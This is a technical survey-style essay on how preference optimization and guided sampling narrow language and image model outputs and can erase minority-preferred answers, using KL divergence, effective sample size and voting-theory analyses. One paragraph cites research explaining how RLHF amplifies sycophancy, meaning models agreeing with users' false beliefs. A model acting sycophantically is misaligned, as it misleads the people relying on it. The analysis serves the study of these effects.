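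These estimates overstate the loss of visible variety. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and small shifts in each multiply just as small shifts in tokens do. Strong guidance also oversaturates colors, which moves q away from p without necessarily making the images more alike. The estimates also assume that the model's predictions are exact. Still, the gap suggests that a better sampler could match the prompt equally well while losing less diversity. At the same KL divergence, adaptive projected guidance achieved 20 to 30 percent more alignment than the standard method on the newer model FLUX.2, though it sometimes did worse on DiT-XL/2.

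### Turning up the guidance scale

Metzer and colleagues also varied the guidance scale g on FLUX.2. At g = 1, images for the same prompt differed widely in layout, light, pose and style. At g = 6.25, a recommended setting, every image of a corgi in space showed it in the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Images of houses still differed in building and framing at g = 13. The same scale can therefore remove very different amounts of variety depending on the prompt.

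To measure this, they define a coverage index, exp(−KL), which is a published version of the order-1 fraction. However, its reference is the model's distribution over all images without a prompt, which is broader than p. The extra divergence caused by guidance equals KL(q‖p) plus the gain in alignment with the prompt, so the index shows a larger loss than exp(−KL(q‖p)) whenever alignment improves.

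Two checks support the index. Across 100 ImageNet classes, those that lost more coverage under guidance also lost more diversity by the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct images, adjusted for similarity. The rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.79 for the ideal tilt, but only 0.46 to 0.53 for the actual sampler. The second check used prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without extra guidance. The index tracked the share of COCO's photographs of everyday scenes that match each prompt, apart from an offset common to all prompts. That result is good evidence that exp(−KL) can stand for a share of real images, though it does not test the further narrowing that guidance causes.

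The diversity lost to guidance depends on its timing as well as its strength. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces variety in the overall image when applied in the early steps and in the details when applied in the late steps. In one test with a futuristic city, raising the guidance late made the flying cars nearly identical from image to image. The paper proposes concentrating guidance in the middle steps.

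The starting noise also affects diversity. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) generated ten images for each of 1,000 prompts and found less variety where the model's predictions with and without the prompt differed more at the first step (rank correlation −0.4). They therefore adjust the starting noise to reduce this difference. In a toy problem with nine clusters, samples reached five clusters from ordinary starting noise and all nine from the adjusted noise, with the rest of the sampling procedure unchanged.

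## Do minority-preferred outputs disappear first?

Under preference optimization, the outputs with the lowest weights lose the largest fraction of their probability, but these are not always the outputs a minority prefers. An output is rare if the reference policy p seldom produces it, and minority-preferred if only a minority of the population prefers it to the alternatives. Neither property implies the other. In an earlier example, tea was minority-preferred although half of p's outputs recommended it, and a model may rarely produce the kind of answer most users would choose.

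### A set survives in proportion to its average weight

Let A be a set of outputs, such as all the answers that recommend tea. Its survival ratio is its probability under q divided by its probability under p. Since q(y) = p(y)w(y),

q(A)/p(A) = (sum of p(y)w(y) over A) / p(A) = E_p[w | y in A].

The survival ratio is therefore the average weight of the set's members. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result for both KL-regularized reinforcement learning and best-of-N. The change in a set's probability equals the covariance, under p, between membership in the set and the weight. Written out, this is

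q(A) − p(A) = p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × (average w inside A − average w outside A).

They use the formula to explain sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. Sycophancy grows if the agreeing answers have higher weights on average than the correcting ones. The formula also applies to any other set of answers. A rare set can lose at most a few percentage points, because p(A) is small, but that can be nearly all of its probability.

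At the optimum, an answer's weight depends on its reward or reward rank, so rarity alone does not lower it. Two answers with the same reward keep the same fraction of their probability even if one is a thousand times rarer. Power sampling is an exception because its reward is log p(y), which is low for rare answers by definition.

A low average reward does not guarantee a low average weight either. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as optimization gets stronger. Suppose that p recommends coffee and tea equally often. Every coffee answer has a reward of 0.5. Nine tenths of the tea answers have a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 2, so tea's average is only 0.2. At β = 2, tea falls from 50 to 48 percent. At β = 0.5, where optimization is stronger, tea rises to 70 percent, but 86 percent of the tea answers are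 then ones with a reward of 2. Someone who prefers the tea answers with a reward of 0 would therefore see far fewer of them.

### When rarity does matter

Rarity matters more when training stops short of the optimum because the probability of common answers grows faster than that of equally good rare ones, as Sinha and colleagues showed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to different kinds of correct solution. As one kind becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a training sample and its expected effect on the update approach zero. In the paper's 16-sample groups, a solution with a probability of 1 percent appears in 15 percent of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in 1.6 percent.

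Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. But when all correct solutions have the same reward, this objective favors none of them over the others, so d'Aliberti and colleagues argue that the concentration must come from the way training proceeds. For equal rewards, the second explanation seems right. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared three training methods on five kinds of problem, such as coloring a graph or writing a Python function. The chance that two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type, whereas an exponential tilt would have left that chance unchanged for each problem.

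Rare answers can also get lower rewards because they are unfamiliar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that found a "typicality bias" in human preference data, meaning that people favor familiar text. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a × log p(y), where a is the strength of this bias. Substituting this into the tilt gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/β) × exp(quality/β).

With a = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent on p(y) is 1.5. Two equally good answers that start at 90 and 10 percent end at 96 and 4, whereas they would not change without the bias. But some of the penalty on rare text may be justified. The same paper cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature, which produces less probable text, increases incoherence more than novelty.

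### When pooled votes rank a minority's answer low

A reward model fitted to everyone's votes gives the minority's answer the lower reward when there are only two answers, but not necessarily when there are three or more. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled rewards follow the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to the optimized policy, showing that at the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the weights q(y)/p(y) rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

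Suppose 60 percent of labelers rank coffee first, tea second and cola last, while the other 40 percent rank tea first, cola second and coffee last. Coffee beats each of the other drinks in 60 percent of comparisons. Tea beats coffee in 40 percent of comparisons and cola in all of them, for an average of 70 percent. Tea therefore gets the highest reward and the highest weight, even though only a minority ranks it first and it loses to coffee in a direct vote.

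This outcome depends on which answers the labelers compare. If both answers in each pair are random draws from p, tea gets a higher reward than coffee only if p recommends cola more than a fifth of the time. The reference policy therefore affects both the rewards and the starting probabilities. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of one answer to the comparisons can change the rewards of the others, so a model that writes many paraphrases of one suggestion could shift the ranking.

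The outcome also depends on how developers process the votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Coffee wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can also give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the coffee drinkers claimed to prefer cola to tea, tea's average would fall to 40 percent and coffee would come first.

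Borda count thus protects a minority's favorite answer if most other people find it acceptable. It tends to rank polarizing answers low, and Halpern and colleagues cite the classic criticism that it favors bland answers over distinctive ones. These results assume unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and the survey describes cases in which a simple model of this kind ranks two answers in the wrong order even though every labeler agrees which is better.

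### How an 80–20 split becomes a million to one

Even when the ranking of two answers matches the majority's view, optimization can exaggerate the size of the majority. Let s be the share of labelers who prefer answer y to answer y′. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes with a reward difference of log(s/(1 − s)). The exponential tilt divides this difference by β and exponentiates it, so

q(y)/q(y′) = p(y)/p(y′) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

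Slocum and colleagues give the optimized policy as q(y) ∝ p(y) × s^(1/β), where p is the reference policy, s is the share of people who prefer answer y, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With an 80–20 split, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1, which gives it a probability of 99.9999 percent.

The KL penalty does little to keep minority-preferred outputs from disappearing. If a model starts evenly split between the majority's answer and the minority's, moving all the probability to the majority's answer raises the average reward by 0.69. This also produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, but at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.069.

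The table gives the minority answer's probability at the optimum for different splits, starting from an even reference policy. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Labelers' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 1.7% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ % |
| 80–20 | 20% | 0.0001% | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ % |

The policy reproduces the labelers' split at β = 1, but at lower values even a modest majority is enough to remove the minority's answer. This matters because opinion is often more evenly divided than 80–20. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined survey questions by country in the GlobalOpinionQA dataset and found that in 56.8 percent of cases, no option had more than 60 percent support. The figure was 41.8 percent in a second dataset, VITAL.

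Slocum and colleagues also argue that the optimal policy would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people barely cared which word it used. For a 51–49 split, the table supports this at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1, where the policy still chooses the less popular word 40 percent of the time.

The result holds only if the reward model fits the votes exactly and training reaches its optimum. Developers often stop training well before that. For more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among many options. The share s is then the share of people who rank an answer first. In their survey on income inequality, the option with 55 percent support would get 99.996 percent of the probability with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives every option equal probability. The coffee,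 tea and cola example breaks the Plackett–Luce assumption, which is why a drink that only 40 percent of people rank first can come out ahead.

An answer that loses a vote may still be acceptable to most people. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. A method that concentrates on the winner would also remove some responses that most annotators accepted.

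The ESS fraction reveals little about which answer disappeared or how many labelers preferred it. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the minority's answer then nearly vanishes, the fraction is 0.50 whether the labelers split 60–40 or 80–20. It would also be 0.50 if the majority's answer nearly vanished instead.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference policy, p. Even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, the tilt at β = 1 multiplies the odds from the votes by the odds p gave the two answers. The optimized policy therefore matches the votes only if p gives both answers equal probability. When p strongly favors one answer, the result can be what Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences.

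The same mechanism can suppress a majority's preference. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer tea but p recommends coffee 99 percent of the time. At β = 1, optimization raises tea's share only from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, a survival ratio of 1.5. Tea was almost absent from the start and optimization failed to bring it back, so comparing q with p would not reveal the problem.

Optimizing harder by lowering β reduces the influence of p but amplifies the majority preference. In this example, tea gets 37 percent at β = 0.1 and almost 100 percent at β = 0.01. It would match its 60 percent share of the votes at β = 0.081. With an even reference policy, matching the same votes would require β = 1, so no single value of β matches the votes on every prompt. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

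The researchers drew random pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair to see how unevenly reference policies assign probability. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly. They suggest length may be the reason, since longer responses tend to be less probable.

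This measurement does not show that whole viewpoints are nearly absent from p. A model might give the one-word answer "Coffee" a probability of 0.3 and spread another 0.3 evenly over a thousand longer answers that recommend tea. Each tea answer would be a thousand times less likely than "Coffee", although the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

GX-Chen and colleagues include both mechanisms in their explanation of collapse. On their project page, they list the exponential effect of reward differences, which Slocum and colleagues also describe, and the persistence of the reference policy's bias, which Xiao and colleagues address. But they want all high-quality answers to be equally likely, while the other two groups judge a policy by whether it matches people's preferences.

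Suppose p recommends coffee 80 percent of the time and tea 20 percent, and the public is split the same way. A policy that stays at 80–20 matches the public, and both drinks have a survival ratio of 1. GX-Chen and colleagues would still call that policy insufficiently diverse if coffee and tea count as equally good answers. At β = 1, the optimized policy moves to 94–6, because the tilt multiplies the model's existing 4-to-1 ratio by the public's 4-to-1 preference.

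### An example with four kinds of answer

The following example separates rarity from reward. It applies the exponential tilt at β = 0.5 to four kinds of answer, and answers of the same kind have the same reward.

| Kind | Share under p | Reward | Share under q | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 47.2% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 30% | −1 | 3.8% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 5% | +1 | 34.9% | 6.97 |
| 4 | 15% | 0 | 14.2% | 0.94 |

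The rarest kind grows sevenfold, while the second most common loses 87 percent of its share. Kinds 1 and 4 keep the same fraction of their original shares, although one was more than three times as common as the other. If the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, 27 percent of votes favor kind 2 over kind 1, so kind 2 is an answer that p often gives but only a minority prefers.

The effective number of kinds, a measure of spread equal to 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, is 2.74 both before and after optimization. The ESS fraction is 0.33, which correctly shows that q has moved far from p. But about 80 percent of E_p[w²] comes from kind 3, so the low fraction mostly reflects the growth of a popular answer and gives little information about the loss of kind 2.

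A policy that removed kind 2 completely and kept the others in proportion would have an ESS fraction of 0.70. By that measure it would preserve twice as much of p, but the people who prefer kind 2 would never get the outputs they prefer.

### Survival by reward rank

The comparison between methods also depends on reward rank. The next table divides p's output into fifths by reward and gives the survival ratio of each fifth, as a percentage, under best-of-16 and under an exponential tilt of bell-curve rewards. It uses the weights derived earlier, and both methods have a KL divergence of 1.835 nats.

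| Part of p's output | Best-of-16 | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring fifth | 0.000000003% | 1.5% |
| Second fifth | 0.0002% | 6% |
| Middle fifth | 0.14% | 17% |
| Fourth fifth | 14% | 47% |
| Highest-scoring fifth | 486% | 429% |

In the earlier comparison of these two methods, the tilt preserved the median answer better despite its lower ESS fraction. The table shows the same pattern in each of the lower four fifths. If a minority's preferred answers fall in any of these fifths, choosing the method with the higher ESS fraction would harm that minority.

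Best-of-N suppresses a minority's preferred answers most when they all rank below everything else. If these answers make up 20 percent of p's output, their probability falls to 0.2^N, which is 4 percent for N = 2, 0.16 percent for N = 4 and about 7 in a trillion for N = 16. Rarity matters in this case. A lowest-ranked set that makes up half of p's output falls only to 0.5^N, or 6 percent at N = 4, because its best members rank higher than those of a smaller set.

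Such complete separation is unlikely when reward models also score clarity, accuracy and style. A well-written minority answer may outscore a poorly written majority one. If the minority's answers had the same reward distribution as the others, their survival ratio would be 1 for any N.

### When minority-preferred outputs survive or grow

If a reward doesn't depend on what people disagree about, optimizing it leaves the balance between the two sides unchanged. Suppose 80 percent of readers prefer an algebraic proof and 20 percent a geometric one, and a verifier checks only whether a proof is correct. At the optimum, correct proofs of both kinds have the same survival ratio. If a quarter of p's answers are correct, correct proofs of each kind become up to four times as common.

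A minority of the public can be the majority of the labelers. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' admissions example, training disfavors answers about the Pell Grant because most of the company's customers come from high-income families. If most customers were low-income, the same training would make those answers more common, whatever the rest of the public wanted.

The smaller group can also score higher by its own standard than the larger group does by its own. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulated a majority that valued harmlessness at 70 percent and helpfulness at 30 percent, and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. In all of these experiments, the majority's average score was negative and the minority's was positive. A group's size is therefore not enough to predict its reward, though the scores don't show which group was more satisfied because they come from different mixtures of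 reward models.

Finally, a minority's answers can become more common because optimization removes bad answers. Suppose that 60 percent of p's answers are garbled, 20 percent recommend coffee and 20 percent recommend tea, and that labelers prefer coffee to tea by 60 to 40. If the garbled answers have a very low reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 recommends coffee in 69 percent of its answers and tea in 31 percent. Tea rises from 20 to 31 percent of all answers, even though its share of the readable answers falls from 50 to 31 percent.

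## Can a limit on KL divergence or effective sample size protect a minority?

A developer who wants to preserve diversity could cap the KL divergence from the reference policy or set a minimum ESS fraction. Unless it is very strict, neither limit guarantees that a small group's preferred outputs survive, because removing a small share of p barely changes the overall distribution.

### The least it can cost to erase a set of outputs

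Let A be a set of outputs with probability a under p and b under q. Suppose we replace each output with a yes-or-no label for whether it belongs to A. Merging outputs in this way averages their weights, so it cannot increase the divergence. This is the data-processing inequality, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the version for a single set:

KL(q‖p) ≥ b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

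If q erases A, then b = 0 and the bound becomes −log(1 − a). A policy reaches this minimum when it multiplies the probability of every other output by the same factor. Such a policy is a hard filter with an ESS fraction of 1 − a. The same merging argument gives E_p[w²] ≥ b²/a + (1 − b)²/(1 − a). The table applies both formulas to groups of different sizes.

| Share of A under p | Least KL to halve it | Least KL to erase it | Highest ESS fraction if halved | Highest ESS fraction if erased |
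|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015 | 0.010 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.105 | 0.973 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.037 | 0.223 | 0.941 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.092 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.60 |

Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, and a cap at that level would allow a policy to erase a set of outputs with a 47 percent share. Best-of-4 would still draw 5 percent of its answers from that set, even if it ranked every output in the set below all the others.

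Using a different order of ESS does not help protect a minority. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that when a distribution is restricted to a subset, its Rényi divergence from the original is the same at every order. Even a cap on the largest weight fails, since a policy can erase a minority with a 10 percent share without raising any weight above about 1.11.

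The optimum of KL-regularized training never sets a probability to exactly zero, but nearly erasing a minority requires almost as much KL divergence as erasing it completely. Cutting a 10 percent share to 0.01 percent requires at least 0.1046 nats, and erasing it requires at least 0.1054.

These are worst cases, and the reward determines how close a real policy comes to them. A reward that penalizes one viewpoint and treats all other answers alike would produce almost exactly the policy that erases that viewpoint with the least KL divergence. Under the same limit, a reward that penalizes only garbled text would remove garbled text instead. Most reward models also score style, accuracy and length, so much of the divergence comes from changes unrelated to the minority.

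A tight KL limit prevents a policy from discarding most of p, but not from discarding a small part. A policy that keeps only 1 percent of p's probability has a KL divergence from p of at least 4.6 nats. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) concludes that a policy can concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward responses while staying close to p, but this holds only if p gives that set enough probability.

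### What a strict limit would cost

To guarantee that every set with a 10 percent share keeps at least half of it, a developer would have to hold the KL divergence below 0.017 nats. By the square-root bound given earlier for sub-Gaussian rewards, the average reward could then rise by at most 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4 if rewards follow a bell curve. The equivalent ESS limit of 0.973 allows a gain of at most 0.17 standard deviations, because the gain is the covariance between weight and reward. A limit strict enough to protect small groups would therefore prevent most of the benefit of optimization.

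Such limits also make it harder to restore a group that is underrepresented in p. Raising a group's share from 1 to 10 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 0.144 nats, about fourteen times the minimum needed to erase the group, and leaves an ESS fraction of at most 0.55. A rule that the fraction must stay above 0.9 would therefore block this increase, even though it would allow the group to be erased.

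A cap on the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), gives more protection. With a cap of 0.105 nats, a set that starts with 10 percent of the probability would keep at least 1.6 percent.

A KL penalty guarantees less than a cap, since a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove this for groups of answers that follow the same reasoning strategy. If the best group's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on that group. They prove the same for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For the KL penalty, the required lead follows from the exponential tilt. If the best group starts with 25 percent of the probability, a lead of 5.7β gives it 99 percent, which at β = 0.1 is a reward difference of 0.57. The paper concerns methods of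 solving math problems, but the calculation applies to any division of outputs into groups with a fixed reward for each.

### Averaging over prompts weakens the limit

Developers usually limit the average KL divergence over prompts, and most prompts do not divide people. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts are contested and that q equals p on all the others. Erasing a 10 percent share on every contested prompt then gives an average KL divergence of 0.01 × 0.105, or about 0.001 nats.

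More generally, let K be the average budget and c the fraction of prompts that are contested. If the policy spends the whole budget on those prompts, it can erase a share of up to

1 − exp(−K/c)

on each of them. With K = 0.1 and c = 0.01, this leaves 10 nats per contested prompt, enough to discard all but 1 part in 22,000 of p. Actual training would distribute the divergence according to the rewards. Closely divided questions produce small reward differences, so they would take little of the budget. Lopsided ones, where the minority is small, would take more.

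Averages of ESS have the same weakness. If q erases a 10 percent share on 1 percent of prompts, the average ESS fraction is 0.999. Averaging E_p[w²] first and then taking the reciprocal also gives 0.999. If a few answers instead grow so much that the fraction on each of those prompts falls to 0.0001, averaging the fractions gives 0.99, while averaging E_p[w²] first gives 0.01. The second method therefore detects extreme concentration better, but neither would show the loss of a small group. A separate limit on each prompt would prevent this dilution, although it would still permit the erasures in the table.

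### ESS does not depend on whose outputs disappear

Martino and Elvira's first requirement for any ESS formula based on weights is symmetry, which means that rearranging the weights among the samples must not change the result. This makes sense for judging an estimate, where no particular sample ought to have a large weight. But when ESS is used to measure representation, symmetry means that it doesn't depend on whose samples have the large weights.

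Suppose a city's chatbot suggests ten uses for a vacant lot, each with probability 10 percent, and optimization removes one and rescales the rest. The ESS fraction is 0.9 and the KL divergence is 0.105 nats whether the removed suggestion is a playground that 30 percent of residents want most or a parking garage that nobody wants. ESS of any order is also the same whichever suggestion is removed, so identifying who lost requires information about people's preferences that the weights do not contain.

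### A method that falls back when ESS is low

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses ESS to decide how far to move a model's answers toward a country's values. The method, DISCA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In the main test, the model chooses which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and the goal is to match the preferences people in each country reported.

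For each country, DISCA prompts the model with four personas based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Three represent age groups and one represents the whole country. The method records how strongly the model favors one option under each persona and averages the four scores into a consensus. It then draws random shifts around the consensus and weights them by a utility function in which a loss to one persona counts more than an equal gain to another. With α as the ESS of these weights divided by the number of shifts, the new score is

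α × consensus + (1 − α) × base model's score + refinement.

DISCA computes the refinement, a weighted average of the shifts, in two separate runs and shrinks it if they disagree. A run contributes nothing if its ESS fraction is below 0.1. In the formula, α is the lower of the two runs' fractions, with a minimum of 0.1. If the consensus is 1.0 and the base model's score is 0.2, α = 0.65 gives a score of 0.72 before refinement, while α = 0.1 gives 0.28. A final step blends the score with a running average of earlier scores for the same country.

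The ESS here counts candidate shifts to a score, so it does not measure how much of the model's output distribution survives. It gives whole countries modest protection against bad results. Dao-Sy and colleagues examined 40 combinations of country and model. With the consensus and the running average but without the ESS blend, the answers moved further from human preferences in 5 of them. Adding the blend reduced this to 4 and cut the worst deterioration from 0.087 to 0.065 on their distance scale. It also slightly reduced the average improvement, from 0.087 to 0.083.

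Minorities within a country get much less protection. At least one persona was worse off, by the method's own utility function, in 51 percent of scenarios with one model and 53 percent with another. α tended to rise with disagreement among the personas in the first model (rank correlation 0.34) and had almost no relationship with it in the second (−0.08), so it does not reliably fall when they disagree.

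Falling back to the base model helps a minority only if the base model's default is closer to that minority's view. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite evidence that these defaults resemble the views of Western, educated and rich populations. The personas also differ mainly by age, so a religious or ethnic minority has no persona of its own. The paper proposes an explicit constraint to protect the worst-off persona and recommends treating strong disagreement as a reason to abstain or refer the decision to someone else.

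### Measuring each group separately

Survival ratios by group would supply the information that ESS lacks. Suppose we divide p's outputs into groups that do not overlap. Group g has share a_g under p and survival ratio s_g. Let F_g be the ESS fraction within the group, which compares the relative probabilities of its outputs before and after optimization. The definitions then give

E_p[w²] = Σ a_g × s_g² / F_g.

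A group that disappears has s_g = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so losing it changes the total very little.

Both s_g and F_g matter. Suppose a minority's outputs have a 10 percent share under p, spread over fifty equally likely answers, and q puts the whole 10 percent on one of them. The survival ratio is 1 even though 49 of the fifty answers are gone, while F_g is 0.02. If the majority's outputs do not change, the overall ESS fraction is 1/(0.9 + 0.1/0.02), or 0.17. If q had erased the minority's outputs instead, the fraction would have been 0.9. Overall ESS therefore falls much further when a minority is reduced to a single answer than when it is removed.

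A common group's survival ratio is easy to estimate by sampling if the samples are large enough. If a group's share falls from 10 to 5 percent, 1,000 answers from each policy give an estimated ratio of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08. With 100 answers from each, the standard error is about 0.26, too large to reliably distinguish a halved share from an unchanged one. An audit needs separate results for each contested prompt, so each prompt needs a large enough sample. For a language model, one can also sample the group's answers from p and average their computed weights. This can detect survival ratios far too small to measure by sampling from q, but it may miss rare answers whose weights have become very large.

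Researchers can already report results by group when they define the groups in advance. *SharedRep-RLHF* gives separate average scores and win rates for its simulated minority and majority at several minority sizes. Scores measure how well the outputs suit each group on average, so they can supplement survival ratios but not replace them.

A developer could also set a floor, such as requiring each group's outputs to keep at least half of their original share. The floor would have to take effect early in training, because the training signal for an answer fades as it becomes rare. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the average size of the direct signal for a kind of answer with probability π is at most 2Bπ(1 − π), where B is the largest possible advantage. At a probability of 0.1 percent, this limit is about 1/90 of its value at 10 percent.

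All of these measures require someone to decide which outputs belong to which group. An answer may appeal to several groups, and a group's preferred answer to one question is weak evidence of what it would prefer on another. Even the more limited task of grouping solutions by reasoning strategy is difficult. Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how training on one answer changes the probability of others. They call tracking each strategy's probability during training impractical, and use recognizable solution methods as a substitute.

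Classification errors can also hide a loss. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every minority-preferred answer but also labels 2 percent of the others as minority-preferred. If the true share falls from 10 percent to zero, the measured share falls from 11.8 to 2 percent. The measured survival ratio is then 0.17, although the true ratio is zero.

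## What do measurements on trained models show?

One can estimate the ESS fraction for a prompt from a sample of answers and their probabilities under both p and q. Studies of trained models usually measure how much a model's answers differ from one another instead. These studies have found large losses of variety, but few of their results directly test the formulas derived so far.

### Estimating ESS from a sample of answers

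To get the log weight of an answer, one adds up, token by token, the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign. There are then two ways to estimate E_p[w²]. One is to draw answers from p and average w². The other is to draw answers from q and average w, because

E_p[w²] = Σ p(y)w(y) × w(y) = Σ q(y)w(y) = E_q[w].

The second way, sampling from q, usually works better because q produces the answers with large weights more often. Anyone with the trained model can do this, although importance sampling is normally used where q can't be sampled directly.

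A small sample still tends to overstate the ESS fraction if a few answers have very large weights. Suppose 99 percent of q's answers have a weight of 3 and the other 1 percent have a weight of 1,000. The average weight is about 13, so the true fraction is 0.077. A sample of 50 answers from q has a 61 percent chance of missing the rare answers, in which case the estimate is 0.33.

The order-1 fraction, exp(−KL), is much less sensitive to whether the sample includes the rare answers. In this example it is 0.31, and a sample without them gives 0.33. Averaging log w over answers sampled from q gives an estimate of the KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that this estimate is unbiased but can be negative in a small sample, although the true KL divergence never is.

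The usual formula never gives an ESS below 1, so 1,000 draws from p cannot show a fraction below 0.001. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a common check, which estimates the error from the variance of the same draws, can pass long before the sample is large enough. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting a sample size only when that average is small, for example below 1 percent.

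Language models allow another check, because their weights can be computed without an unknown constant and should therefore average 1 over draws from p. In the earlier example with a million equally likely answers, one of which q strongly favors, 1,000 draws from p almost always give a perfect ESS of 1,000. But their average weight is only 0.5, because the sample missed the one answer that holds half of q's probability. The check can fail when the missing answers add little to the average weight. In the example with weights of 3 and 1,000, a large sample from p that missed the answers with weight 1,000 would average about 0.99, even though those answers supply three quarters of E_p[w²].

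The measurement also depends on sampling settings. Many studies use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. An answer that q produces may then have zero probability under p, which makes its weight infinite. Using the models' full distributions avoids this, but the result no longer describes the answers that users see. Numerical error also accumulates over long answers. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, note that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. If the log-probabilities differ randomly by about 0.01 per token, the log weight of a 1,000-token answer is off by about 0.3.

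The ESS that developers monitor during reinforcement learning cannot replace these estimates, because it does not compare q with p. The version that Fakoor and colleagues use also averages over tokens instead of multiplying the ratios along an answer, so length alone does not lower it. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that such a diagnostic equals 1 when the answers come from the current policy. A model that had collapsed onto a single answer would therefore still score 1 if its training data came from its current policy.

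### Strings and meanings

ESS computed from whole answers counts every change of wording as a loss. As noted for guided sampling, the fraction for strings is never higher than the fraction for meanings, and it can be much lower. In the first example of string and meaning diversity, p had ten phrasings of coffee and ten of tea, all equally likely. The policy that keeps one phrasing of each drink has a fraction of 0.1 for strings and 1 for meanings. The policy that drops tea and keeps every phrasing of coffee has a fraction of 0.5 for both.

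A low ESS fraction for strings can therefore occur without a loss of diversity in meaning. Checking for such a loss requires grouping answers by meaning, which is easiest for math problems, where answers with the same final result belong together. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that even with many samples, the models they started from gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. With so few groups, a researcher could estimate the ESS fraction for final answers by counting how often each one appears, at least for the common ones.

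### An early comparison, and a surprise about the KL penalty

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts from each version. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in their embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

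This agrees with the expectation that preference optimization narrows a model's output, but many other explanations would predict the same result. A second experiment is more informative. At the optimum of KL-regularized training, a larger β keeps q closer to p, so it should raise the ESS fraction. But when Kirk and colleagues increased β, the summaries of each post became less diverse.

Over part of the range of β, the optimum can lose variety as it moves toward p, as the two-answer simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues showed. It cannot do so over the whole range, because a very large penalty would bring back the fine-tuned model, which was more diverse. Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum. A faulty penalty seems a less likely cause, since Kirk and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, the form that Shah and colleagues found correct. Whatever the cause, the result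 is evidence against using β alone to predict how much variety will remain.

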